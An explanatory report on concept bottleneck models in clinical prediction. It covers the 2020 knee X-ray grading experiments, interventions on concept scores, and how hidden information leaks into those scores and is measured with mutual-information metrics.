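# Concept bottleneck models in clinical prediction: how biological concept scores are made and whether they drive the model's decision

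## What a concept bottleneck is and what it means for its scores to be faithful

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that predicts in two steps. It first turns a patient's data into scores for a short list of named properties, called concepts, and then computes its prediction from those scores alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might be "bone spurs" and "joint space narrowing". For a tumour sample, they might be "B cells" and "cytotoxic T cells" (immune cells that kill infected or cancerous cells). An ordinary neural network predicts from the data without first scoring named concepts.

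COMPASS, a large concept bottleneck model published in July 2026, predicts whether a patient's cancer will respond to immunotherapy, a treatment that helps the immune system find and destroy tumour cells. *BioCOMPASS* (Hashim, Soboczenski and Cairns, 2026) explains that COMPASS reduces a tumour's gene activity to 44 concept scores and computes the probability of response from them. Zitnik Lab's announcement, *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Nature Medicine* (2026), says the model "highlights the biology driving that response", a claim that a bottleneck architecture only partly supports.

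### From input to prediction

The patient's data, x, might be the pixels of an X-ray or the activity levels of thousands of genes. A neural network condenses x into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input but has no named parts. The concept encoder, g, includes this step and outputs the concept scores, ĉ = g(x), with one number per concept. The hat marks the scores as estimates of the concept labels, c, which are the true values that an expert or a measurement would supply. The prediction head, f, then maps the scores to the clinical prediction, so *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes the whole model as f(g(x)).

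The head is usually the simple part. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, developers in that field typically restrict it to a linear or monotonic form, so raising a given score always pushes the prediction in the same direction. Most of the model's complexity is in g, which the reader cannot follow.

A black-box model also has an embedding, but predicts from it directly. Researchers often look for concepts in the embedding afterwards with a probe, a small separate classifier trained to read a concept such as "narrow joint space" off the embedding. A successful probe shows that the embedding contains information about the joint space, but not that the prediction uses it. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) point out in *From Neural Activations to Concepts* that the probe is trained independently of the model and may find a mere correlation. Koh and colleagues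 stress that it is also hard to test whether the joint space affects the output, because nobody knows how to alter the embedding so that only the joint space changes. In a bottleneck model, researchers can test this quickly by changing one score and running the head again.

(The term "post-hoc concept bottleneck model" is confusing here. It refers to a model whose developers freeze an existing network and fit a concept layer and a new head on top. The final prediction does pass through the concept scores, so this is a real bottleneck and not a probe.)

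### Why clinicians want named scores

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring What Matters* that people need to be able to "verify, contest, and correct" automated decisions, and use melanoma as their example. A black-box model gives a dermatologist a probability of cancer. A concept model also gives her scores for dots and streaks, which she already uses as diagnostic cues. She can check the photograph for streaks. She can agree that they are there but object that the model lowers the probability of melanoma because of them when it should raise it. She can also overwrite a wrong score and get a new prediction.

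How much clinicians want an explanation depends on the situation. The acute-care staff interviewed for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* wanted to be able to follow the model's logic and override its recommendations. An HIV clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* expected to open an explanation only when the prediction conflicted with their own judgement. Most of the clinicians interviewed about ECG software in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its answer, as long as its accuracy was high. Some added that there is no time to ask in an emergency. The case for named scores is therefore strongest when a clinician disagrees with the model and has time to find out why.

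American regulation provides another reason to make sure concept scores are named correctly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes certain decision-support software from that category. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets the law, and *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, lists the criteria for exclusion. One of several is that the software should let a professional independently review the basis for its recommendation. Named scores appear to provide such a basis, but they do so only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

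### A worked example

Suppose a model predicts response to immunotherapy from three concept scores, each between 0 and 1. Its linear head multiplies each score by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant to get z, and converts z into a probability with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A positive weight means a higher score raises the predicted chance of response. The weights and scores below are invented for illustration.

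| | Weight | Model's score | Contribution | Corrected score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cytotoxic T cells | +3 | 0.2 | +0.6 | 0.8 | +2.4 |
| B cells | +1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Cell proliferation | −2 | 0.6 | −1.2 | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| Constant | | | −0.5 | | −0.5 |
| Sum z | | | −0.6 | | +1.2 |
| Probability of response | | | 35% | | 77% |

The model initially predicts 35%, in part because its score for cytotoxic T cells is low. A pathologist then examines a stained slice of the tumour, finds it full of these cells, and raises the score from 0.2 to 0.8. This increases the sum by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and the prediction to 77%. The other two scores stay the same, and the model isn't retrained.

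Replacing a concept score with a corrected value and having the head predict again is called an intervention. It tests only the head, because the corrected score bypasses the encoder for that concept. Skirzyński and colleagues treat editing the input as a second kind of intervention. For example, a user might digitally sharpen the dots in a skin photograph until the encoder detects them, which tests the encoder and the head together.

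Researchers often summarise such predictions across many patients with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who responded gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a model can have an excellent AUROC even if the response rate among patients given a 77% prediction is far from 77%.

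In leave-one-group-out testing, researchers train the model on every group of patients except one, test it on the group they left out, and repeat this for each group. A group may be a patient cohort, a cancer type or a treatment. The results give some idea of how the model would do at a hospital, or on a disease, that was absent from its training data.

### Four tests of faithfulness

None of these measures of predictive performance shows whether the T-cell score is about T cells. Researchers discuss this problem as one of faithfulness, but they define the term differently. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) starts from a general definition, that a faithful explanation accurately reflects the model's true reasoning. It derives two conditions for a bottleneck from this definition. The model must detect the concepts correctly,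 and the scores must encode no information beyond those concepts. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, based only on how closely the scores match the true concepts on the data the model is meant for. A model can satisfy one requirement and fail another, so it helps to distinguish four of them.

1. *Route.* Does the prediction pass only through the concept scores?
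2. *Meaning.* Does each score track the biology it is named after?
3. *No extra information.* Does each score carry its own concept and nothing more?
4. *Correction.* Does changing a score move the prediction as changing the named concept should?

An engineer can settle the first by inspecting how the parts connect. The model passes if f receives only ĉ. It fails if the developers add a side channel from the input to the prediction, as they may do when the concepts leave out something important. Koh and colleagues note that nobody can then intervene cleanly on a single concept, since the side channel may also carry information about it. Some networks fail more completely because they compute the concept scores and the prediction separately from the same embedding, so overwriting a score doesn't change the prediction.

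A model can pass the route test even if its scores don't measure the concepts they are named after. For example, if an embedding consists of two numbers, 5 and 3, a "concept layer" could compute their sum, 8, and name it "T cells", then compute their difference, 2, and name it "B cells". The names are nonsense, but the head loses no information because it can recover the embedding from the scores, as (8 + 2)/2 = 5 and (8 − 2)/2 = 3. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove a general version for a layer of random weights that mixes the embedding into scores. If the embeddings lie in a flat subspace, the original classifier is linear, and there are at least as many scores as dimensions in that subspace, then some head rebuilds the embedding exactly and reproduces the black-box model's prediction for every input. High task accuracy (how well the model predicts the clinical outcome) is therefore no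 evidence that the scores mean what their names suggest. That evidence has to come from concept accuracy, the match between scores and concept labels, measured in the relevant patients, because an encoder that recognises B cells in one kind of tissue may fail in another.

A concept score can predict its concept accurately and still carry other information, which researchers call leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. Its concepts describe the tumour at that site, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. During training, the encoder can learn to include information about spread in a score labelled as a feature of the local tumour.

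The head in the worked example can illustrate this with two patients who both have plenty of cytotoxic T cells and otherwise identical scores. The encoder gives a T cell score of 0.7 to the patient whose cancer has spread and 0.9 to the other. With a cut-off of 0.5, both scores count as "present", which is correct. But the head returns 71% for the first patient and 82% for the second, and a doctor reading the scores would attribute the difference to T cells. If she confirms the cells in both patients and sets both scores to 1, both predictions become 86%, which removes the information about spread without her knowing it was there.

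If a concept is informative about the outcome, its score should be too, so a test for leakage has to look for information beyond what the concept provides. Parisini and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are independent. They compare the mutual information between score and outcome with that between concept label and outcome, and count any surplus in the score as leakage. They also count as leakage any information a score carries about other concepts beyond their natural association. For example, T cells and B cells may rise together in real tumours, so a T cell score can be informative about B cells without leakage. Both comparisons need concept labels, so nobody can run them directly where the true concept has not been measured.

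The correction test requires a standard for how the prediction should change. A reasonable benchmark is the prediction that suits a patient whose true concept value is the corrected one. If T cells are associated with better response, a head that lowered the chance of response when the pathologist reported more T cells would fail the test. Corrections that make predictions worse across many patients are a warning of leakage, because the head was relying on information that the true concept values do not contain. However, Parisini and colleagues caution that good results after correction do not rule leakage out. Correlated concepts cause a further difficulty. If the encoder missed the T cells, it may have missed the B cells too, and a doctor who corrects only one of them gives the head a combination that few real patients have.

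The architecture thus guarantees the first test, but the other three require evidence. In any bottleneck without a side channel, the scores drive the prediction, even if the scores are random and their labels invented. The claim that the named biology drives the prediction is much stronger. It requires that the scores measure the concepts they are named after, and that the head uses this information rather than something else stored alongside it.

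A claim about the biology that drives a patient's response is a stronger claim, because it is about the patient rather than the model, and intervening on the model's concept scores cannot establish it. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling in an arthritic knee. Swelling may correlate with severe arthritis without causing it, so correcting a wrong swelling score can improve the model's grade even though producing or relieving the swelling itself would not change the arthritis.

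## Grading knee arthritis from X-rays: the first clinical test, 2020

Researchers can check a concept score's accuracy only if the true value has been recorded. Knee osteoarthritis was a convenient first test because radiologists judge its severity from a short list of visible features, and a large study had stored their readings of those features along with the X-rays.

By 2009, researchers had built models that recognised faces and animals through named properties. Ordinary neural networks soon outperformed them, and researchers came to assume that using named concepts reduced accuracy. A few specialised systems revived the design around 2018, including one for retinal disease. In 2020, Koh and colleagues tested whether this assumption was true. They also studied how the prediction changes when a person corrects the concept scores, which earlier work had not explored.

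### The X-rays, the grade and the ten concepts

The Osteoarthritis Initiative followed people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used X-rays from the first visit and four yearly follow-ups, which gave 36,369 observations (one knee at one visit) from 4,172 patients. They randomly assigned 2,456 patients to training, 421 to a validation set for choosing settings, and 1,295 to the final test. Because each patient was in only one group, a model couldn't do well on the test by recognising a knee it had seen in training.

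The models had to predict the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the most widely used scale of severity. The grade depends mainly on bone spurs, narrowing of the gap between the bones, and sclerosis (hardening of the bone beneath the cartilage). The descriptions below follow *A proposed modification to the Kellgren and Lawrence classification for knee osteoarthritis* (Alarcón Perico, Camacho Uribe and colleagues, 2024).

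| Original grade | What the X-ray shows | Level in the 2020 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No narrowing or reactive bone changes | 0 |
| 1 | Doubtful narrowing, possible spurs | 0 |
| 2 | Definite spurs, possible narrowing | 1 |
| 3 | Moderate spurs, definite narrowing, some sclerosis, possible deformity of the bone ends | 2 |
| 4 | Large spurs, marked narrowing, severe sclerosis, definite deformity of the bone ends | 3 |

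The ten concepts come from the same features. The thighbone meets the shinbone on the inner and outer sides of the knee, which gives four bone surfaces. Radiologists had scored spurs and sclerosis on each surface (eight concepts) and joint space narrowing on each side (two more). They had also scored eight rarer features, such as cysts, but Koh and colleagues dropped these because each was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays and including them made the predicted grades less accurate.

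The labels had one large gap. Radiologists scored narrowing for everyone, but scored spurs and sclerosis only for participants who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues entered zero for all other participants, assuming that people who never had diagnosed arthritis had none of these features. The concepts then could not distinguish most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so the researchers merged the two grades.

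### Resizing one layer

Koh and colleagues started with ResNet-18, an image-recognition network already trained on everyday photographs. It condenses an X-ray into an embedding. After it, they added a layer that outputs ten numbers, then a small three-layer network that converts those numbers into a grade.

If the network is trained only to grade accurately, the ten numbers can contain any information that helps. To turn it into a concept bottleneck, the researchers added a penalty for any difference between each number and the radiologist's score for a different concept, such as spurs on the inner side of the thighbone or narrowing on the inner side. Developers can do the same with almost any network by choosing a layer, resizing it to one unit per concept, and adding the penalty. The model needs concept labels only during training, because it computes the scores for a new patient from the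 X-ray alone.

The black-box model in the comparison had the same layers, including the layer of ten numbers, but no penalty. The prediction head was a small neural network rather than the weighted sum in the worked example above, so a reader can't see from a list of weights how each concept affects the grade.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Training adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong its outputs are. In this experiment, the loss was the squared difference between prediction and label for both the concepts and the grade. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes.

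In *independent* training, the concept encoder g learns to predict the radiologists' concept labels from X-rays, and the head f separately learns to predict the grade from those same labels. The researchers connect the two parts only afterwards, so the head then has to work with the encoder's imperfect scores, which it did not receive during training.

In *sequential* training, the researchers freeze the same encoder, run it on the training X-rays, and train the head on the scores it produces. The head can then learn to compensate for the encoder's consistent errors. If the encoder tends to score severe narrowing as moderate, for example, the head can learn to associate a moderate score with more serious disease.

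*Joint* training adjusts both parts together to minimise a combined loss:

Σᵢ [ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ (ĉᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼ)² ]

Here i indexes the X-rays and j indexes the ten concepts. The true and predicted grades are y and ŷ, and the true and predicted concept values are c and ĉ. The weight λ sets how much a concept error counts relative to a grade error.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that encoder A has a squared grade error of 0.20 and a total squared concept error of 0.50, while encoder B has errors of 0.15 and 0.90. With λ = 1, the losses are 0.70 for A and 1.05 for B, so training selects A, whose scores are closer to the radiologists' readings. With λ = 0.01, the losses are 0.205 for A and 0.159 for B, so training selects B. A small λ therefore allows scores to drift from the concepts they are named after whenever this improves the grade. The joint model approaches the black-box model as λ approaches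 zero, and the sequential model as λ grows without limit. For the knees, Koh and colleagues used λ = 1, which gave the most accurate grades on the validation set among settings that kept concept accuracy high.

### What the bottleneck cost

The table gives root mean square errors, meaning the square root of the average squared error. Errors for the grade are measured in levels on the scale from 0 to 3. Errors for each concept are measured in standard deviations of that concept's labels, so a model that always guessed the average would have an error of about 1. The ± figures are two standard deviations across repeated training runs.

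| Model | Error in the grade | Average error in the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 0.529 ± 0.004 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.527 ± 0.004 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.543 ± 0.014 |
| Black-box model | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 0.680 ± 0.038 (by probe) |
| Black-box model without the ten-number layer | 0.443 ± 0.008 | – |
| Concepts as a side task | 0.425 ± 0.010 | – |

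The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on this task. The sequential and joint models predicted the grade slightly better than the black-box model, and the independent model did about as well. The black-box model also passed its information through a layer of ten numbers, but removing that layer made no real difference, so it did not put the model at a disadvantage.

The main reason is that radiologists use these same features to assign the grade, so a model restricted to them loses very little. In a later experiment on the same dataset, described in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) trained an independent bottleneck that assigned the correct level to 69% of knees. When they replaced all ten scores with the concept labels, accuracy rose to 96%. Most of the model's mistakes therefore came from misreading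 the X-ray, and very few from information missing from the concept set. The 96% is slightly inflated, though, because anyone who never reached grade 2 has a zero for all eight spur and sclerosis concepts, and those zeros come from the person's grades rather than from a reading of the X-ray.

Extra labels also help a network learn. Koh and colleagues show this mathematically for a simplified case in which all relationships are linear and the input affects the outcome only through the concepts. They compare the excess error of an independent bottleneck with that of a black-box model, meaning the amount by which each exceeds the error of the best possible predictor. As the training set grows, the ratio of the two is at most

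((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where k is the number of concepts, d is the number of values in the input, σ_C² is the noise in the concepts, and σ_Y² is the noise that remains in the outcome once the concepts are known. With ten concepts, a thousand input values and four times as much noise in the outcome as in the concepts, the limit is (0.01 × 4 + 1)/(4 + 1), or about 0.21. The bottleneck would have about a fifth of the excess error. It gains because it has to learn only ten weights from the noisy outcome, and can learn the rest from the cleaner concept labels. This advantage depends on having the right concepts.

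The same researchers trained models to identify 200 bird species from photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour, and there the bottleneck did reduce accuracy. The black-box model misidentified 17.5% of birds, the joint bottleneck model 19.9%, and the other two bottleneck models about 24%.

### Concepts as a side task

A developer could also use the concept labels to train a better black-box model. In the side-task version, the network predicts both the concepts and the grade from the same internal layer, so the grade doesn't depend on the concept predictions. Its error of 0.425 was close to that of the best bottlenecks and lower than the ordinary black-box model's 0.441. Much of the bottleneck's small advantage may therefore have come from the additional labels rather than the bottleneck itself.

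This model fails the route test, because overwriting its concept scores leaves the grade unchanged. Adding a side channel to a bottleneck can have nearly the same effect. When Zabounidis and colleagues gave the knee model an unrestricted side channel, its accuracy rose from 69% to 72%, but correcting all ten concepts raised it only to 78%, compared with 96% without the side channel. They also replaced each knee's concept scores with those of another knee chosen at random. This reduced the ordinary bottleneck's accuracy to 39%, but the side-channel model still graded 67% of knees correctly, so its grades depended little on the concepts. Training the side channel to share as little information as possible with the concepts raised accuracy after correcting all ten to 94%. However, accuracy without corrections fell to 67%, so the side channel no longer improved on the ordinary bottleneck's 69%.

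### Correcting the scores

For the intervention experiment, Koh and colleagues used the dataset's labels to simulate a radiologist's corrections. They corrected one concept first, then added the others one at a time until all ten were corrected.

They corrected each concept on its own across the validation set and ranked the concepts by how much the predicted grades improved. They then corrected concepts in that order, from most to least helpful, for every test patient. They report this rule but not the ranking, so it isn't clear whether narrowing or spurs came first. Because they tested each concept alone, two overlapping concepts, such as spurs on facing surfaces of the same side, can both rank at the top.

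Correcting two concepts reduced the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the others before any correction but had the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected, because its head was trained on radiologists' readings, the same kind of input the corrections supplied. The sequential and joint heads were trained on the encoder's scores, which have a different distribution, so each correction moved their inputs further from their training data. Developers who expect doctors to make frequent corrections therefore have a reason to accept slightly worse predictions without them.

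Two variations show that interventions can work badly even in a model with good predictions:

- *A joint model with λ = 0.01.* Replacing its scores with the true values slightly *increased* the error. Its scores matched the concepts less closely, and the head had adapted to whatever they contained instead.
- *A linear head.* Corrections helped less than with the three-layer head, although the two versions had similar accuracy beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. One possibility is that the grade depends on combinations of features, which a weighted sum represents poorly, and that errors in the encoder's scores hide this weakness until somebody removes them.

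The second result matters because so many clinical models have linear heads.

A fixed order can also waste a doctor's time on a feature the encoder has already identified with confidence. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, chose a separate order for each patient. Their method favours concepts whose scores are uncertain and whose correction would probably change the prediction, and it can subtract a penalty for labels that are expensive to obtain. For the same number of corrections, it improved predictions more than a fixed order did on the knee X-rays, chest X-rays and bird images.

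No radiologist took part in either study. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but say that careful human studies would be needed to test this. Real doctors would not always agree with the dataset, as the simulated corrections do. Readers often differ even on the overall grade. Alarcón Perico and colleagues list seven earlier studies in which agreement between readers ranged from 0.33 to 0.85, on several scales where 1 is perfect agreement.

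### Smaller training sets and changed backgrounds

The bottleneck also needed fewer X-rays. The sequential model, trained with concept labels on about 6,000 observations, predicted the grade as well as the black-box model trained without them on the full set of about 25,000. Koh and colleagues point out that this may suit medicine, where finding another patient can be expensive but a doctor who is already looking at an X-ray can add a few more scores cheaply. On the bird photographs, the sequential and independent models had no such advantage.

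The researchers tested the models under changed conditions only with birds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, with one type of background per species. Robins, for instance, might always appear against the sky in training but on grass in the test. The black-box model misidentified 63% of the test birds and the bottleneck models 48–50%. Many species share a wing colour, and each colour therefore appears on many backgrounds, so the background is less useful for predicting colour than for predicting species. They tested the knee model only on patients from the same study as its training patients, so the experiment does not show how it would perform at an unfamiliar hospital.

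### The knee model under the four tests

All three bottlenecks pass the route test by construction. The evidence that the scores measure what their labels name is good but incomplete. Across the ten concepts, the average correlation between score and label was 0.84 in patients the model had not seen. But spurs, narrowing and sclerosis tend to worsen together, so a score that tracked only overall severity would correlate with all of them. A linear probe on the black-box model, which was trained to predict only severity, reached 0.72. Showing that the score for inner thighbone spurs tracks those spurs in particular would require knees where the features differ in severity. Koh and colleagues did not report results for such knees separately. The scores can also be fragile. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, found that deliberate,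 imperceptible changes to an X-ray could alter the scores without changing the predicted grade.

The experiment did not measure whether the scores carried information beyond the concepts themselves, a problem known as leakage that other researchers reported in models of this kind the following year. Independent training offers some protection, because the encoder is never trained on the grade and the head is never trained on the encoder's scores. Joint training directly rewards the encoder for storing anything that helps predict the grade, and the failed corrections at λ = 0.01 suggest that something like this can happen.

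The falling error in the correction test shows that the head usually responded usefully to true concept values. But the error is an average over many knees, so it doesn't show that the head responds appropriately to each of the ten concepts, or to combinations of scores that were rare in training.

All of this evidence depended on radiologists scoring every concept in thousands of X-rays, except where the researchers filled in zeros. Few clinical datasets have such labels. Without them, developers cannot train an encoder in any of these three ways, measure its concept error, or simulate a doctor's corrections.

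## How concept scores come to carry hidden information, and how it is measured

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues tested the knee models for leakage in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). Using the same X-rays, they trained models with only one concept score in the bottleneck, repeating this for each of the ten concepts. As a benchmark, they predicted the grade from the radiologists' labels for that concept alone. If a score contains only information about its concept, the model should predict the grade no better than the benchmark.

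| Source of the concept values | Average error in the grade, one concept | Range across the ten concepts | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 0.47 | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.64 | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.68 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Radiologists' labels (benchmark) | 0.69 | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint models easily beat the benchmark. One had an error of 0.44, about the same as the black-box model in the original experiment, although the true values of its only concept gave an error of 0.80. The score for that concept must have contained most of what the network could detect about the severity of the arthritis. Training encourages leakage unusually strongly when nine of the ten concepts are missing, so the table doesn't show how much the full model leaked. But it does show that penalizing concept errors at the weight Koh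 and colleagues chose does not prevent leakage.

Margeloiu and colleagues also made attribution maps for photographs of birds. These maps estimate how much each part of an image affects a score. The map for "wing pattern" highlighted the entire bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg, even where the model had predicted the concept correctly. Independent training did not fix this. One likely reason is that every bird of a species has the same concept labels in this dataset, so a network can get the leg colour right by recognising the species. The maps are weaker evidence than the knee results, since Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing attribution methods may be poorly suited to bottleneck models.

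### Predicting odd and even from irrelevant concepts

Margeloiu and colleagues attributed leakage to joint training, in which the encoder learns from the outcome as well as the concept labels. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage also occurs when the encoder is trained without the outcome.

One experiment trained a concept bottleneck model to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. It used two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and excluded every image of a 4 or a 5. Both concept labels were therefore "no" for every remaining image and contained no information about the outcome. The concept predictor was trained first, and the head was then trained on its scores. If the scores had also contained no information about the outcome, the head should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of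 the time.

The scores could carry hidden information because they were probabilities, not yes-or-no answers. An encoder's probability for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary between 4s and everything else. A 9 might get 0.02 and a 0 might get 0.0001. Both round to "no", but the difference gives some information about the digit's shape. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

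Concept scores can carry hidden information even when the concepts are meaningless. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues divided the images with random planes and treated the side of each plane on which an image fell as a "concept". A head using the encoder's scores was 59% accurate with one such concept and 92% accurate with 100, compared with 99% for a network that used the pixels directly. The scores for a long list of concepts can thus carry most of the information in the input, whatever the concepts are called.

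Hidden information in concept scores can mislead anyone who draws biological conclusions from a concept model. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a score for "increased tremor" that predicts Parkinson's disease, but its success does not establish that tremor itself is strongly associated with the disease in the data.

### What causes leakage

A soft score can take any value in a range, while a hard score is only 0 or 1. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) built a dataset in which the concept was easy to detect but unrelated to the outcome. Soft scores predicted the outcome with 86% accuracy, and rounding them to 0 or 1 reduced this to 50%.

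Rounding concept scores can discard useful information, because doubt about a concept can help predict the outcome. In another dataset from Lockhart and colleagues, one outcome occurred only where the concept was impossible to determine. Rounded scores gave 52% accuracy. When they ran the encoder repeatedly with random parts switched off and averaged the rounded answers, accuracy rose to 95%. The average measures how consistent the network's answers are, and they do not regard this as leakage. But a concept label of 0 or 1 cannot represent doubt, so a measure that compares scores with labels would count it as leakage.

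Joint training rewards the encoder for leaking extra information into the concept scores. Parisini and colleagues found that raising λ, the weight on concept errors, reduced leakage at first, but leakage then levelled off above zero. At λ values of about 10 or more, some models failed to learn the task and others leaked more again.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested an incomplete concept set. They created three independent yes-or-no concepts, made the outcome positive whenever at least two were present, and then left out the third concept. The first two determine the outcome when they agree, which happens half the time. Otherwise one can only guess, so the best possible accuracy from those two concepts is 75%. A joint bottleneck with only those two concepts exceeded 90%, and each of its scores predicted the missing concept with an AUROC of about 0.75. When a spare, unlabelled unit was added,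 it did not reliably learn the missing concept, and the named scores still leaked.

Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from five datasets and trained models at three values of λ. Leakage increased in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and λ. Missing concepts also cause leakage in a model of acute lung injury described later in this report.

A very flexible head can decode irregular patterns in the scores, but Parisini and colleagues found that a head that is too rigid for the task makes the encoder leak more. Suppose T cells improve a patient's chances only when the tumour also displays a certain protein. A linear head is easy to interpret, but it gives T cells one fixed weight and cannot represent this condition. Joint training can get around the limit by lowering the T cell score in patients without the protein, so the score no longer measures T cells alone. In their experiments,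 making the true relationship non-linear while keeping a linear head increased leakage in 7 of 9 cases.

The form of the scores can be too flexible. Models that passed on logits, the unbounded numbers that a network converts into probabilities, leaked more hidden information than models that passed on the probabilities. Concept embedding models, which use a vector for each concept, leave even more room for leakage.

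### A worked example

Suppose a concept agrees with the outcome in 75% of patients, and half of all patients have a positive outcome. The encoder gives a score of 0.9 or 0.7 when the concept is present and 0.3 or 0.1 when it is absent. In each pair, the higher number goes to patients with a positive outcome. With 200 invented patients:

| Patients | True concept | Outcome | Model's score | Corrected score |
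|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Present | Positive | 0.9 | 1 |
| 25 | Present | Negative | 0.7 | 1 |
| 25 | Absent | Positive | 0.3 | 0 |
| 75 | Absent | Negative | 0.1 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, concept accuracy is 100%. The concept's AUROC is 1, because every patient with the concept scores higher than every patient without it. But each score also encodes the outcome, so a non-linear head that predicts "positive" for scores above 0.8 or between 0.2 and 0.5 is right for all 200 patients.

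A doctor now replaces every score with the true value, 1 or 0. The head predicts "positive" for everyone with a score of 1 and "negative" for everyone with a score of 0, and in each group it is right for 75 patients and wrong for 25. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, even though the doctor made no mistakes. A simpler head with a single cut-off at 0.8 would also benefit from the leak, with 87.5% accuracy before the corrections and 75% after.

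To measure the leak, we need the entropy of the outcome, H(y), which is the uncertainty about it in bits. A balanced yes-or-no outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the true concept is known, the outcome is split 75 to 25, and the remaining uncertainty is

H(y | c) = −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.811 bits.

Knowing the concept reduces uncertainty about the outcome from 1 bit to 0.811 bits, so their mutual information is I(c; y) = 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. The model's score removes all the uncertainty, so I(ĉ; y) = 1 bit. The score's surplus information about the outcome is therefore 1 − 0.189 = 0.811 bits.

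### Concepts-task leakage and interconcept leakage

Parisini and colleagues define the concepts-task leakage (CTL) of concept i as this surplus, divided by the entropy of the outcome:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

In the example, CTL = (1 − 0.189)/1 = 0.811. CTL always lies between 0 and 1. If a score is less informative than its concept, the formula returns zero, because this indicates poor detection, not leakage. A model's overall CTL is the average across its concepts.

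Interconcept leakage (ICL) makes a similar comparison for two concepts, i and j:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

The first term measures how strongly the two scores depend on each other, and the second measures how strongly the true concepts depend on each other. If T cells and B cells were unrelated across patients but the B cell score duplicated the T cell score, ICL would be 1.

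Correlation is easier to compute, but it can miss information that one concept's representation carries about another concept. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to keep its concept representations uncorrelated and could still predict each concept from the representations of the others.

### How well CTL and ICL predict the effect of corrections

If leakage matters in practice, models with higher CTL and ICL should do worse when someone corrects their concept scores. Parisini and colleagues tested this with an intervention score. They trained a new head on the true concept labels, then corrected every concept in the model under test and subtracted the accuracy of the model's own head from that of the new head. A score of zero means that the model uses true concept values as well as a head trained on them.

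Models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in this score. On artificial images of coloured shapes, two models that differed only in λ (0.1 and 0.01) both had 100% concept accuracy and 100% task accuracy. After all the corrections, the model with λ = 0.1 did as well as the fresh head, while the model with λ = 0.01 did 67 percentage points worse. The latter also had higher CTL and ICL.

Across many models on eight datasets or dataset versions, the correlation with the intervention score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL, from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL, and from −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score. The Oracle Impurity Score uses small extra networks to predict each concept from the scores for the others, and it was well above zero even for models with hard scores.

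CTL and ICL both had their lowest correlations on the only medical dataset, a set of skin photographs with 18 visual concepts and a benign or malignant outcome. A correlation of 0.49 means CTL accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the intervention score (0.49² = 0.24). A dermatologist could use CTL as a warning sign, but not to predict how a particular model will respond to corrections.

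The intervention score is also an imperfect standard and can miss leakage. In the worked example, the leaking model has a CTL of 0.811 but an intervention score of zero, because its head reaches 75% after correction, which is the best any head can do with the true concept.

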